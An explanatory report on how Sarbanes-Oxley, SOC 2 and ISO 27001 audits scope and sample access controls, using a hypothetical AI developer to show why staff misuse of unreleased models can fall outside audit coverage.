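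## What does a Sarbanes-Oxley auditor test, and why only systems that affect the accounts?

Companies choose which systems their SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors examine, but in a Sarbanes-Oxley audit the auditor chooses, by working out where the company's published accounts could be wrong. She normally leaves out any system that couldn't affect the accounts, however sensitive it is.

### Management's assessment and the auditor's opinion

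Section 404(a) of the Act requires the managers of a listed company to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year and publish their conclusion. This control consists of the procedures that give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable. Under section 404(b), the firm that audits the accounts gives its own opinion on the same controls. As in a SOC 2 examination, the managers can't base their conclusion on the auditor's tests.

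Smaller listed companies are exempt from section 404(b). Private companies generally don't have to comply with either part, so a privately owned AI developer may never have had an audit of this kind.

### From the accounts down to the login

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for these audits, requires a "top-down approach". The auditor starts by finding the figures in the accounts that could be wrong by enough to mislead investors, then traces them back through the company's processes and software to the controls that protect them.

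Suppose a listed AI developer sells access to its models, charges by the token (a piece of text about as long as a short word), and has revenue of $6 billion a year. Its auditor has decided that an error of $50 million would be material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. Revenue could easily be wrong by that much if the company recorded sales that never happened, left out real ones, or recorded the wrong amounts.

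She would probably do a walkthrough next, following one transaction, perhaps a single customer request, from start to finish. A meter counts the tokens, and a billing program multiplies the count by the customer's price and puts the total on an invoice. The invoice goes into the general ledger, the master record from which the company prepares its accounts. At each step, she would ask the staff what could go wrong. For example, the meter could miss requests, or a salesperson could give a friend a refund.

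She then chooses which controls to test. The company might have software calculate every invoice, require a finance manager to approve large refunds, and compare the meter's monthly total with the invoices. She needs to test enough controls to cover each risk, but she can skip any whose failure couldn't lead to a material misstatement.

Staff access matters because the other controls depend on it. Suppose an auditor checks in May that the billing program multiplies correctly. That is weak evidence that it still does in November if any engineer could have altered the program in between. So she also tests the IT general controls, which cover access, program changes and computer operations that the financial systems depend on. If those controls work, she can rely on a calculation she tested once. In later years, she may reuse the result without repeating the test if she confirms that the program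 hasn't changed.

### Testing access to the billing system

Many of these tests resemble those in a SOC 2 examination, but the auditor runs them on the systems she has picked and considers what each login could do to the accounts. For the developer's billing system, she might do the following.

| Subject | Auditor's test | What could go wrong in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| New logins | Looks for an approval dated before each sampled login began to work | Someone without authority issues refunds |
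| Leavers | Compares the personnel department's list of leavers with the dates on which administrators disabled their logins | A former employee changes a customer's price |
| Access reviews | Checks that the list was complete and that administrators carried out the owner's decisions | Someone who changed jobs can both request a refund and approve it |
| Application administrators | Lists everyone who can change the billing program's settings and checks that they need to | An administrator alters the price table |
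| Database administrators | Takes a separate list from the database | An administrator edits usage records without going through the billing program |
| Operating system administrators | Takes a separate list from the servers | An administrator replaces the billing program or deletes its logs |

If the company rents its billing software as an online service, the supplier runs the program and the servers, but the company still decides which of its staff have logins. The auditor can rely partly on a SOC 1 report, which covers a supplier's controls that bear on its customers' accounts, but she has to check that the report covers the right systems and a recent enough period. KPMG's *From Theory to Practice* (2026), a set of webcast slides with anonymous examples of inspection findings, describes an audit team that relied on an outside supplier's viewership figures for a media company, but the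 supplier's report didn't cover the tool that produced them.

She usually tests many of the controls before the year-end date that her opinion covers, and then checks whether anything important has changed since.

### From a late removal to a material weakness

A SOC 2 auditor who finds that administrators disabled a login late normally reports it as an exception, whatever the login gave access to. A Sarbanes-Oxley auditor grades the failure by the misstatement it could allow in the accounts. The lowest grade is a deficiency, meaning that a control can't be relied on to prevent or catch errors in time. A significant deficiency is serious enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting. A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement won't be prevented or caught in time. An auditor can find a material weakness even if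 no misstatement has occurred.

Suppose administrators disabled a leaver's login 23 days late. If the login was for the support tool, which shows customer records but can't change any amounts, the auditor would probably never have tested it. If it allowed refunds of up to $1,000 a day, the most anyone could have given away in that time is $23,000. That is far below $50 million, so the delay by itself would be a minor deficiency.

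The answer changes if the leaver was a database administrator who could edit any customer's usage, and a dozen other people had the same rights without needing them. All the company's revenue from usage depends on that database, so the auditor would look for another control that could catch a false entry. The monthly comparison of the meter's total with the invoices wouldn't help if both figures come from that database. A separate count of requests, on a system these people can't reach, might help if the finance staff investigated differences well below $50 million. The PCAOB accepts a compensating control only if it is precise enough to catch a material misstatement. Without one, the auditor would probably report a material weakness.

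One material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion. The auditor can't give a qualified opinion instead, as a SOC 2 auditor sometimes could. The adverse opinion appears in the annual report and identifies the weakness. She reports significant deficiencies to the audit committee (the board members who oversee the accounts) and lesser ones to management, but she doesn't publish these deficiencies or her tests. Investors who read a favourable opinion therefore can't tell whether the company did its access reviews on time.

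Weak access controls do lead to adverse opinions. KPMG's *IT controls and ICFR* (2024) cites a study of disclosures from 2004 to 2022 by the research firm Ideagen Audit Analytics, which found that IT problems had become the most common issue in adverse opinions for the first time. KPMG says weak control of administrator access, including late removal of access for people who have left, is a recurring cause. The study's IT category also includes badly managed program changes, so it has no separate count for access.

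### Billing records and research prompts

The AI developer in the example probably keeps two similar-looking logs. One records customers' requests, with the time, account and number of tokens, and the other records the prompts its own researchers send to an unreleased model.

KPMG lists five questions for deciding whether a system belongs in a Sarbanes-Oxley audit. If every answer is no, the company can generally leave the system out. One question is whether the company relies on an outside supplier's SOC report for the system. The answer here is no, because the developer built both logs itself. The table applies the other four questions, and its last column covers KPMG's own example, a system like Microsoft's Active Directory, which many companies use to manage staff logins.

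| Question | Customer usage log | Researchers' prompt log | Staff sign-on system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it produce or handle data that ends up in the accounts? | Yes, token counts become invoices | No | No |
| Does a key control run in it or use its reports? | Yes, the invoice calculation | No | No |
| Do later controls depend on its data? | Yes, the monthly comparison with invoices | No | Yes, approval limits depend on knowing who signed in |
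| Could an administrator misuse it to get a material misstatement past the other controls? | Yes, by adding or deleting usage | No | Yes, by taking on the finance director's permissions |

The prompt log is outside the scope of a Sarbanes-Oxley audit, even if the prompts are dangerous. A researcher could use the unreleased model to plan a break-in at another company, and every figure in the accounts could still be right, because the computing would cost the same as for harmless prompts and the company would record it in the same way.

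The sign-on system is in scope even though it holds no financial data. If researchers and finance staff sign in through the same system, the auditor would test who administers it. That test would partly cover access to the unreleased model, but not what the researchers did after signing in.

### Possible routes from internal use to the accounts

Some accounting questions involve records of internal use. A developer has to divide its computing costs between serving customers and research, and the split affects the profit margin that investors see. If the developer bases the split on logs of internal use, the auditor would have to test those logs because they affect the accounts.

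The same applies if the developer capitalises development costs, recording them as an asset and spreading the expense over later years. US accounting rules generally require companies to count research as an expense immediately, but allow them to capitalise some software development. Managers could therefore raise this year's profits by labelling research as development, so an auditor would want reliable records of how much computing each project used.

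The auditor would still have no reason to read the prompts, and her test of completeness would be too coarse to rule out misuse. If the log missed $200,000 of computing out of several hundred million dollars, she could reasonably ignore the gap, but a researcher could do a great deal with a powerful model for that amount.

The definition of internal control over financial reporting also covers preventing or detecting the "unauthorized acquisition, use, or disposition" of company assets. The PCAOB limits this to cases that could have a material effect on the financial statements. The theft of an unreleased model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) might qualify if the company had recorded the model as an asset and would have to reduce its value. Improper prompts would normally leave the recorded value unchanged.

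Prompts could also affect the accounts through a lawsuit. If a researcher's use of a model injured somebody, the company might have to record or disclose the expected loss. The auditor would then look at how the company's lawyers find out about claims and estimate their cost. She would be unlikely to search the prompt log for harm that nobody had complained about.

Disclosure controls, the procedures for getting information to the people who prepare a company's public filings, extend furthest beyond the accounts. *Making the Connection*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, treats them as distinct from internal control over financial reporting. A serious incident with an unreleased model could fall under disclosure controls if the company had to tell investors about it. However, managers evaluate these controls themselves, and the auditor gives no opinion on them under section 404(b).

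### SEC v. SolarWinds

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, has tried to use a law on accounting controls against poor cybersecurity. In October 2023, it sued the software company SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, after hackers had used the company's product updates to get into its customers' networks.

One of the claims rested on section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires listed companies to keep "internal accounting controls", including controls that allow access to assets only with management's authorisation. The SEC argued that weak cybersecurity controls broke this rule. If the argument had succeeded, the SEC could have policed access under this rule to many systems that have little to do with the accounts.

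No federal court had ruled on the theory before the SolarWinds case, according to Debevoise's *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case* (2024). The SEC had relied on it in an earlier settlement with R.R. Donnelley, a printing and communications company, which paid $2.125 million. On 18 July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed the claim against SolarWinds along with most of the others. He read "accounting controls" as controls over a company's financial accounting.

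He allowed a claim about SolarWinds' published security statement to go ahead. According to WilmerHale, he found that the statement would be "materially misleading by a wide margin" if the SEC's allegations were true, which a judge assumes at that stage.

The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). On 20 November 2025, the SEC agreed to drop the remaining claims permanently, which ended the case without a trial. In its release, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said the decision was an exercise of its discretion and did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

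The ruling interpreted a different provision from section 404, so it doesn't determine what a Sarbanes-Oxley auditor must test, and a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. But the ruling makes it harder to argue that existing law on accounting controls already covers an AI developer's internal systems. Even the SEC's broader reading concerned access to assets, and a researcher the company had authorised to use a model would not obviously have violated the provision under that reading.

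### How well auditors carry out the tests

In 2022 the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms, reviewed parts of 710 selected audits at 157 firms. Its *Staff Update and Preview of 2022 Inspection Observations* (2023) estimates that in about 40% of them the firm had too little evidence for its opinion on the accounts, on internal control or on both. The estimate was 34% for 2021 and 29% for 2020. These are failures of audit work, and the companies' accounts may still have been correct.

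The figure for all audits is probably lower than 40%, because inspectors choose many of the audits they review for their risk. At the firms the PCAOB inspects every year, the expected figure was 42% for audits chosen for risk and 26% for those chosen at random. About half of the audits reviewed didn't include an opinion on internal control.

The inspectors found a common fault in access testing, where some audit teams drew their samples from user lists that the company had produced without checking that the lists were complete and accurate. The PCAOB staff don't say how many audits had this fault, and their findings are several years old.

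KPMG describes an audit of a life sciences company in which the team inspected a log to check for unauthorised changes to the approval steps for accounting entries. The log covered only changes by IT staff, but the company's controller, a senior accountant, also had administrator rights. The team concluded from this incomplete log that there had been no changes.

Another of KPMG's examples resembles the AI developer's billing system. At a technology company, auditors relied on data from a revenue application the company had built, but didn't test whether two of its fields, "state" and "created-at", were reliable. Errors in fields like these could lead a company to record a sale in the wrong year or count a cancelled one.

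Companies struggle with access reviews too. KPMG's *Mastering IT Scoping for SOX Compliance* (2026) reports a poll of more than 2,900 audit and risk leaders, conducted around a webcast in February 2026. Access-review deficiencies were the biggest challenge in Sarbanes-Oxley compliance for 36%, compared with 28% for problems with key reports. The hardest part of access reviews was identifying all the users and roles to review for 39%, reviewers' cooperation and competence for 23%, and finishing on time for 17%.

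The poll measures what people find difficult, not how often reviews fail. Respondents picked from a short list of answers, and people who attend a webcast on this subject may have more trouble with it than most. But their main complaint is more believable because it matches the PCAOB's finding about incomplete lists.

KPMG also recommends that when a reviewer finds someone with access they shouldn't have, the company check what that person did with it. This is the closest a Sarbanes-Oxley access review comes to reviewing conduct, but it applies only to people whose access was wrong, and for the audit the company needs to look only for actions that could have affected the accounts.

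### The SEC's proposal to exempt more companies

On 19 May 2026, the SEC proposed requiring fewer companies to get an auditor's opinion under section 404(b). The present rules depend largely on a company's public float, the value of its shares held by outside investors. Companies with a float of $700 million or more are generally "large accelerated filers" and need the opinion. Many companies in a middle category, called "accelerated filers", also need it.

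According to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026), the SEC would abolish the middle category of filers and raise the threshold for large accelerated filers to $2 billion, which a company would have to meet for two consecutive years. Every company below the new threshold would be exempt, but its managers would still have to make their own assessment under section 404(a).

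The SEC estimates that its proposal would newly exempt 26.7% of listed companies, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. The opinion would remain compulsory for 19.2% of companies, but these account for 93.5% of the total public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors), according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*.

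The present thresholds apply unless the SEC adopts final rules. FilePoint (2026) gave 20 July 2026 as the deadline for comments on the proposal.

A frontier AI developer that listed its shares would probably pass $2 billion easily. But if the two-year condition works as Goodwin describes, even a very large developer could apparently go without an auditor's opinion on its controls for its first two years as a listed company.

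## How much can a sample or a single date reveal?

Auditors under all three regimes usually check a small number of items and draw a conclusion about the rest. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100% of the items in a group to judge a characteristic of the group. Auditors also test at particular times, and their reports cover a particular date or period. This is a sensible way to find out whether a routine control usually works, but a poor way to find something that one person did a few times and tried to hide.

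### How many items auditors test

Auditors generally decide how many items to test by how often the control runs. The White House budget office (OMB, 2005) gave example sample sizes to federal managers who test their own agencies' controls. These are close to the sizes that one practice used, which a former practitioner lists in a comment on Audit Assistant's *What is an appropriate way to select a sample for compliance testing?*, a help page for auditing software.

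| How often the control runs | Times a year | OMB's example | Audit Assistant's range | Chance of missing a single failure with OMB's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Quarterly | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Monthly | 12 | 3 | 2 to 4 | 75% |
| Weekly | 52 | 10 | 10 | 81% |
| Daily | 250 | 30 | 20 to 40 | 88% |
| Many times a day | 10,000 (assumed) | 45 | 25 to 60 | Over 99% |

The last column assumes that the control failed once in the year and that the auditor picks at random. If she checks two of the four quarterly access reviews, she has a 50% chance of missing the one that the owner skipped. The dates of all four sign-offs would reveal a skipped review, but not one that the owner signed without opening the list.

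Firms use these numbers by habit, and auditing standards don't require them. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, by the UK's audit regulator, the FRC, compared the methods of seven large firms. Most started from the AICPA's sampling guide, which no standard requires them to use, but their methods still differed substantially. In the US, the SEC and the PCAOB offer little concrete guidance on test sizes, according to O'Reilly's *Evidence and Testing*.

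Regulators can set sample sizes. One US rule, reproduced by the legal website FindLaw, calls for 29 items from any population of 66 or more, though it allows equally strong methods. Another rule on FindLaw requires auditors in certain attestation engagements to choose their items at random.

### What an auditor learns from a clean sample

Suppose a control fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance that one randomly chosen case is fine is 1 − p, and the chance that n such cases are all fine is (1 − p)^n. A clean sample, with no failures, is unlikely if p is large, so the auditor asks how large p could be before a clean sample would surprise her.

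She first picks a confidence level, c. At 90% confidence, she treats a result as surprising if it would happen less than 10% of the time. She then solves (1 − p)^n = 1 − c, which gives

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n).

If an auditor tests 25 items and finds no exceptions, she can say with 90% confidence that the control fails less than about 8.8% of the time (1 − 0.1^(1/25)). For 60 items with no exceptions, the limit at 95% confidence is about 4.9% (1 − 0.05^(1/60)).

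| Items tested, no exceptions | Limit at 90% confidence | Limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| 45 | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| 60 | 3.8% | 4.9% |

Auditors normally look these limits up. In McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, the limit for 25 items with no exceptions is also 11.3%. One exception raises it to 17.7%.

The formula explains many of the usual sample sizes. *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2025) sets out the method used by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies. GAO auditors usually want 90% confidence that a control fails no more than 5% of the time, so they test 45 items and accept no failures. If they find one failure, they may still rely on the control to a moderate degree, but if they find two, they must conclude that it doesn't work. When they test compliance with a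 law, they may test 32 items if the agency's own controls are effective, and 58 if they aren't.

Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, asked the sampling experts at six large accounting firms what numbers they use in this calculation. Most wanted 90% to 95% confidence, tolerated a failure rate of 5% to 10%, and planned for no failures. An auditor working within those ranges would need to test between 22 and 59 items.

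Once a population is large, its size hardly affects how much a sample reveals about the failure rate. An auditor who tests 60 items out of 10,000 learns about as much as one who tests 60 out of a million. The same small sample is enough to estimate a rate in either case, so auditors don't test more items when there are more records in which somebody could hide something.

The formula also assumes random selection. Five of the six firms that Christensen and his colleagues surveyed let auditors choose "haphazardly", which means picking items without a system while trying not to favour any. People are not very good at this, and an auditor might avoid thick files or files from an office that doesn't answer emails.

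Firms disagree about what to do after a failure. Linford & Co, an accounting firm that carries out SOC 2 examinations, starts with 25 items. If one fails, its auditors extend the sample to 40, and if another fails, to 60. After a third failure, they judge the control ineffective. A control that fails 10% of the time has about a 7% chance of showing no failures in the first sample, and the two extensions raise its chance of passing to about 12%. The loss of rigour is modest, but GAO tells its auditors not to judge an extended sample by the ordinary tables.

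Readers of a SOC 2 report often can't do these calculations, because many auditors leave out the sample size when they find no exceptions.

### Samples of controls and samples of events

When an auditor samples access reviews, removals or alert tickets, each item is a time the company ran a control. Most audits never sample the separate population of sessions, record openings or prompts, which would show what staff did with their access.

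Suppose an AI developer has 2,000 staff who each start two sessions a day with its models, which makes 1,000,000 sessions over 250 working days. Monitoring software raises an alert for 400 of them, and an analyst writes a ticket for each alert. An auditor tests 25 tickets and finds no exceptions, so the analysts probably mishandle fewer than 8.8% of alerts. Her test does not cover the 999,600 sessions that raised no alert. If an engineer used a model five times to look for ways into another company's network, and no alert rule matched, she could not find those sessions however many tickets she read.

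The auditor could sample sessions instead. GAO encourages its auditors to use one sample for several purposes where they can. For each session, she could test the control by checking that the engineer recorded a reason, then test his conduct by reading the prompts to see whether they fit that reason. The sampling arithmetic allows both tests, but a company that chooses its own SOC 2 controls may well require only a recorded reason.

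### Five improper sessions in a million

Even an auditor who samples sessions directly is unlikely to find the engineer. If she picks 60 of the million at random, reads each one in full and would recognise an improper one, her chance of finding at least one of five improper sessions is about 300 in a million (five times 60), or 0.03%.

If she reads a fraction f of the sessions, she misses each improper one with probability 1 − f, and all five with probability (1 − f)^5. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the probability of missing all five has to fall to 5%, so f is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. She would have to read about 450,000 sessions, which at ten minutes each would take about 40 people a year.

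This assumes she recognises every improper session she reads. A skilled engineer could make his prompts look like ordinary security research. If she recognises only half of the improper sessions she reads, she has to read about 90% of the million to have the same chance. If she recognises fewer than 45%, she can't reach a 95% chance even by reading every session. Software that checks every session would avoid the sampling problem, but it could also fail to recognise improper sessions. And no sample from the log could include sessions the engineer kept out of it.

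If the auditor samples 60 sessions and finds none improper, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 4.9% of all sessions were improper. For a million sessions, that means fewer than about 49,000 improper ones. A reader who saw "no exceptions noted" would probably assume a much lower limit.

### The auditors' reply

Auditors can reply that the control is meant to catch individuals, and that they sample only to judge whether it is reliable.

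Sampling works well for most of what auditors test. For example, when administrators fail to remove a leaver's login on time, it is mostly by accident, one late removal rarely does much harm, and a serious breakdown shows up quickly in a sample. If administrators miss 20% of removals, the chance that 25 randomly chosen ones are all fine is about 0.4%. Durney, Elder and Glover, in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, found that error rates in accounting data were significantly lower after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act than in earlier research. They suggest that past criticisms of audit sampling may not be a serious concern for most of its uses. But their evidence is about accounting errors, so it is only weakly relevant to staff who hide what they do.

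A small sample can also reveal something about conduct if the control acts on every event. Suppose the AI developer's software refuses to start a session with an unreleased model until a second person approves it. If an auditor tries 60 times to start a session without approval and the software refuses each time, she has learned something about every session, even if there are a million.

The reply fails for a control that never looks at conduct, such as an access review, and for cases where one event is too many. A failure rate of 5% among 200 leavers means ten late removals, which most companies could tolerate. The same rate would be unacceptable for sessions in which somebody might be planning an attack on a hospital. The auditor could demand a much lower rate, but she would need a larger sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one session in 10,000 was improper, she would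 have to check about 30,000 sessions and find none improper. The engineer's five in a million would still be well below that limit.

The remaining difficulty is that a dishonest engineer can choose who approves his requests. Suppose that 98% of approvals come from managers who read the request, and 2% come from one manager who approves everything. A sample of 60 approvals has a 30% chance of including none of that manager's. If the auditor picks one or two of them, they will probably look fine, since most of the requests he approves are honest. She would conclude that approvals work, which is true on average, but the dishonest engineer will send all of his requests to the careless manager.

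### Choosing the riskiest items

An auditor can improve her odds by sampling from the sessions most likely to involve misuse, such as those that used a model with its safeguards removed, took place at three in the morning, or have no project attached. Suppose this gives her a list of 2,000 sessions that includes four of the engineer's five. If she reads 60 of these, her chance of finding at least one of the four is about 11%, compared with 0.03% for a random sample of 60 from all sessions. She could also read all 2,000, which would take one person about two months.

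GAO distinguishes sampling, which an auditor uses when she wants a conclusion about the whole population, from selection by judgment, which supports a conclusion only about the items she tested. If she selects 2,000 sessions by judgment and finds them all fine, she still can't put a limit on the failure rate among the other 998,000.

Second, the method depends on her guess about what misconduct looks like. An engineer who knows her criteria can work at two in the afternoon and name a real project, and none of his sessions will be on the list. So it makes sense to add a random sample of the remaining sessions. The sample is very unlikely to catch him, but he can't rule that out by learning her criteria.

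Auditors who take a risk-based approach may also test less. OMB lets agencies skip some key controls in a given year if they have been tested within the past three years, have not changed since, and have no known weaknesses. It gives the example of computer access controls that are similar across several systems. This saves work, but if an access control stopped working a month after its test, the agency might not find out for a long time.

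### Dates, periods and the gaps between them

Unlike a SOC 2 Type 1 report, which covers a single date, a Type 2 report covers a period, but a short period can contain very little evidence. A three-month period, for example, includes only one quarterly access review.

Every Type 2 report is also out of date when it arrives. Suppose the period runs from January to June, the auditor finishes in late August, and a customer reads the report in February. By then, nobody outside the company has tested the controls for about eight months. Companies often cover this gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed. The auditor doesn't test that statement. Most companies start the next period the day after the last one ends, and customers tend to expect this. But a company whose controls worked badly in the autumn could leave those months out by starting its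 next period in January, and a customer would notice only by comparing the dates on the two reports.

A Sarbanes-Oxley opinion covers a company's controls on the last day of its financial year. Suppose the auditor finds in April that a dozen people have needless rights to the database behind the company's revenue, and the company removes those rights in August. If she has time to check that the fix works, she can give a favourable opinion in December. She would have to do more work on the accounts for the months before August, because she couldn't rely on the controls then. Investors wouldn't learn of the earlier problem from her opinion, although the company's quarterly filings might mention it. OMB has a similar rule for federal agencies, which report on their controls as of 30 June. If an agency finds a material weakness by that date and corrects it before the end of September, it reports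 both the weakness and the correction.

According to GAO, when auditors test a control before the year end, how much more evidence they need depends on the control's risks, the earlier results, the length of the remaining period and any changes since the test. Asking managers whether anything has changed isn't enough, so the auditor has to inspect some documents or watch someone perform the control. How much of this she does is a matter of judgment.

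An access review has the same limit, because the owner looks at a list from one day. Suppose the company generates its access lists on 31 March and 30 June. An administrator gives a friend access to the support tool on 3 April and removes it on 20 June. The friend's name is on neither list, so neither review would show the access.

If temporary access starts at a random moment in a 91-day quarter and lasts d days, the review's list includes it with probability d/91. That is 11% for ten days of access and about 0.05% for one hour. An auditor who cares about short-lived access should therefore work from the system's record of changes.

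### When staff know the date

The company knows its audit dates well in advance, and the auditor usually sends a list of the documents she wants weeks before she starts. The owner of the support tool therefore has time to do an unusually careful access review the week before the audit, and administrators have time to clear out old logins. That may be all the company needs for a Type 1 report or a year-end Sarbanes-Oxley opinion.

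Tidying up beforehand works less well for a Type 2 report, because the auditor can pick a quarter from before the tidying. To hide a late review, the company would have to alter the dates in its systems, which is fraud, and most people who are merely disorganised won't do that. The company knows when the period starts, though, and may be more careful from then on. Customers would probably be happy with that, so long as the next period starts when this one ends.

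Staff who misuse their access can also avoid the dates under review. If the security team reads the logs for the first Monday of each month, the engineer can misuse his access on other days. An auditor can prevent this by choosing days at random and telling nobody beforehand. Suppose she picks 12 of the 250 working days and examines every session from those days, about 48,000 in all. If the engineer's five sessions were on five different days, she has about a 22% chance of examining at least one. Over three years of the same behaviour and the same kind of audit, her chance is more than half.

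She would have had almost the same chance with 48,000 sessions picked at random from the whole year, so surprise doesn't improve her odds. But if she had announced the 12 days, the engineer would have avoided them, leaving her no chance. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows certifiers to audit clients at short notice or unannounced, for example to investigate a complaint, but ordinary surveillance audits are planned with the client.

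An auditor can also get around the rarity of improper events by staging some. With a senior manager's permission, and without telling the security team, she could have somebody run 60 improper sessions over several months and see how many the team catches. If it catches all 60, the zero-exception formula applies again, and she can say with 95% confidence that the team misses fewer than 4.9% of similar sessions. An engineer who knows the alert rules will write his prompts to avoid them, so the result covers him only if her testers know the rules as well as he does.

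## Who decides which systems a SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate covers?

Under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the company chooses which systems the audit covers. The auditor can draw samples only from those systems, so a company could have careless access controls in one department and still hold an accurate, favourable report on another.

### What management chooses under SOC 2

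Management first picks the service it wants a report on. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, the organisation that provides the service can be a whole company or a segment of one. A company with three products can ask for a report on just one.

Management then draws the boundary of the system. Control Institute's glossary entry *Boundaries of the System* explains that the boundary typically includes the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data that the company uses to provide the service. At the company with the support tool, it would include the tool, the customer database, the servers and the support engineers, and would probably leave out payroll. The billing system could be included because it holds customers' names and addresses, but management might argue that the service runs without it.

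Every SOC 2 report covers security, and management also decides which other categories, such as privacy or availability, to add. A company normally adds a category because it has made promises to customers about that subject or because an important customer asked for it.

Commitments to customers are part of the benchmark, so a company that promises to limit access to authorised staff faces an easier test than one that promises that staff will open a record only when the customer asks for help. Management must disclose its principal commitments in the system description. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) describes this requirement as one of two significant additions to the rules on descriptions for periods ending after 15 December 2018, the other being a duty to disclose certain incidents. Management has some discretion over which commitments count as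 principal, but the auditor can read the contracts and the website and ask why a promise is missing.

### Suppliers and carve-outs

Most software companies rent their servers from a cloud provider, which controls who can enter the data centre. Management can include the provider in the report by using the inclusive method, in which it describes the provider's relevant controls alongside its own and the auditor tests both. The provider must cooperate and make its own written assertion, which a large cloud company has little reason to do for one customer.

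Most companies use the carve-out method instead. Management describes the service it rents and the kinds of controls it expects the provider to have, but the auditor doesn't test those controls and her opinion doesn't cover them.

A company that carves out a provider still has to monitor it, typically by reading the provider's own SOC 2 report every year. The auditor can check whether the company has done this.

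Carve-outs can leave a customer with several reports to read. Suppose a bank buys a customer-service chatbot from a small software company. The software company rents its servers from a cloud provider and its language model from an AI developer, and carves both out of its own report. The bank would need three reports to follow its customers' data from end to end. Even then, the AI developer's report would cover only the part of the developer that answers the chatbot's requests.

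### What the auditor can challenge

The auditor compares management's description of the system with the AICPA's *2018 SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2025), which management also uses to write it. She can object if the description is wrong or leaves out something that readers need to know. Suppose management describes the customer database but not the copy of the same records that its analysts use for statistics. A reader would assume that the controls in the report protect both. The auditor should ask management to add the copy, and if it refuses, she can qualify her opinion on the description.

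An auditor has much less to object to when a company describes a narrow system accurately. If the company asks for a report on one product out of three and describes that product fairly, it is hard to see which criterion the auditor could cite to bring in the other two. But the report does have to cover the systems that product depends on, including a sign-on system that staff use to reach all three.

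The accountant can turn the work down if she thinks the boundary is so odd that the report would mislead people. She can also resist a change halfway through, because under the attestation standards she shouldn't agree to change the terms of an engagement without a reasonable justification. If she finds a dozen people with needless administrator rights to a database, and management then asks her to leave the database out, she should refuse. But management could try to leave it out of next year's report, and if it could show that the service didn't depend on the database, she would have little ground to object. A customer would notice only by comparing the system descriptions in the two reports.

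### ISO 27001's scope statement

Clause 4.3 of ISO 27001 requires an organisation to define and document the boundaries of its information security management system. It must consider its own circumstances, what customers, regulators and other interested parties require, and how its activities depend on other organisations. Within those limits, it can choose to cover the whole company, one office or one product. A typical scope statement might read "the operation and support of the customer service platform from the Leeds office".

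The certifier has slightly more leverage than a SOC 2 auditor, because ISO/IEC 27006-1 requires it to check that the client has dealt with the points where the certified part meets the rest of the business. If the customer service platform runs on servers that a team outside the scope administers, the client would have to treat that team somewhat like an outside supplier. The certifier could then ask who on the team has administrator rights and who checks them, but it couldn't make the client bring the whole team into the scope.

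### The Statement of Applicability

Within the scope, an organisation also chooses which controls to apply. Clause 6.1.3 of ISO 27001 requires it to list the controls it needs, explain why it needs each one, record whether each is in place and justify leaving out any Annex A control. A company that writes all its own software could probably exclude the control on outsourced development without an auditor objecting. Excluding the control on privileged access would be much harder for a company with twenty administrators, because the auditor would ask which part of the risk assessment supported the decision.

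A company can avoid these arguments by choosing a narrow scope. Suppose it doesn't want to review the logs of its research servers. If the servers are in scope, it has to justify not reviewing them or get a manager to accept the risk in writing, and the auditor can question the reasoning. If they are out of scope, no controls apply to them and the company doesn't have to justify each omission. It would still have to defend the scope boundary, which is easier if the research servers have little connection with the certified product.

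The certificate gives the Statement's version number but not its contents, so a customer who wants the list of controls, or the reasons for excluding any, has to ask the company for the Statement. She can then use the version number to check that she received the version the auditor used.

### Where an AI developer's boundary might fall

Businesses that buy access to an AI developer's models mostly want to know who can read their prompts, whether someone could steal them and whether the developer uses them for training. A SOC 2 boundary drawn to answer those questions might look like this.

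| Part of the developer | Inside the boundary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that run released models for customers | Yes | They provide the service |
| Stored customer prompts | Yes | They are the customers' data |
| Tool that staff use to read prompts flagged for abuse | Yes | It gives staff access to customers' data |
| Staff sign-on system | Yes | It controls who can reach everything above |
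| Research cluster (the computers on which staff train new models) | Only if it shares data, servers or administrators with the service | Customers don't use it |
| Unreleased model that only staff can use | Probably not | Customers haven't bought it |
| Log of staff prompts to that model | Probably not | It holds no customer data |

The audit could still cover some internal use if it is connected to the service. If researchers copy customers' prompts to the research cluster, the auditor has a reason to ask who can open the copy. If engineers let an agent running on the unreleased model change the software on the customer servers, the agent has a login on a system inside the boundary, so the auditor can ask who approved its rights and who reviews them. She would have no reason to ask what else staff had the model do.

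A public promise about internal use probably wouldn't change this. The commitments that matter in a SOC 2 examination are those about the service being examined. If the developer announced that it logs and reviews every session with its unreleased models, management could say that this promise is about something else. The auditor might disagree if the developer had put the promise in its customer contracts.

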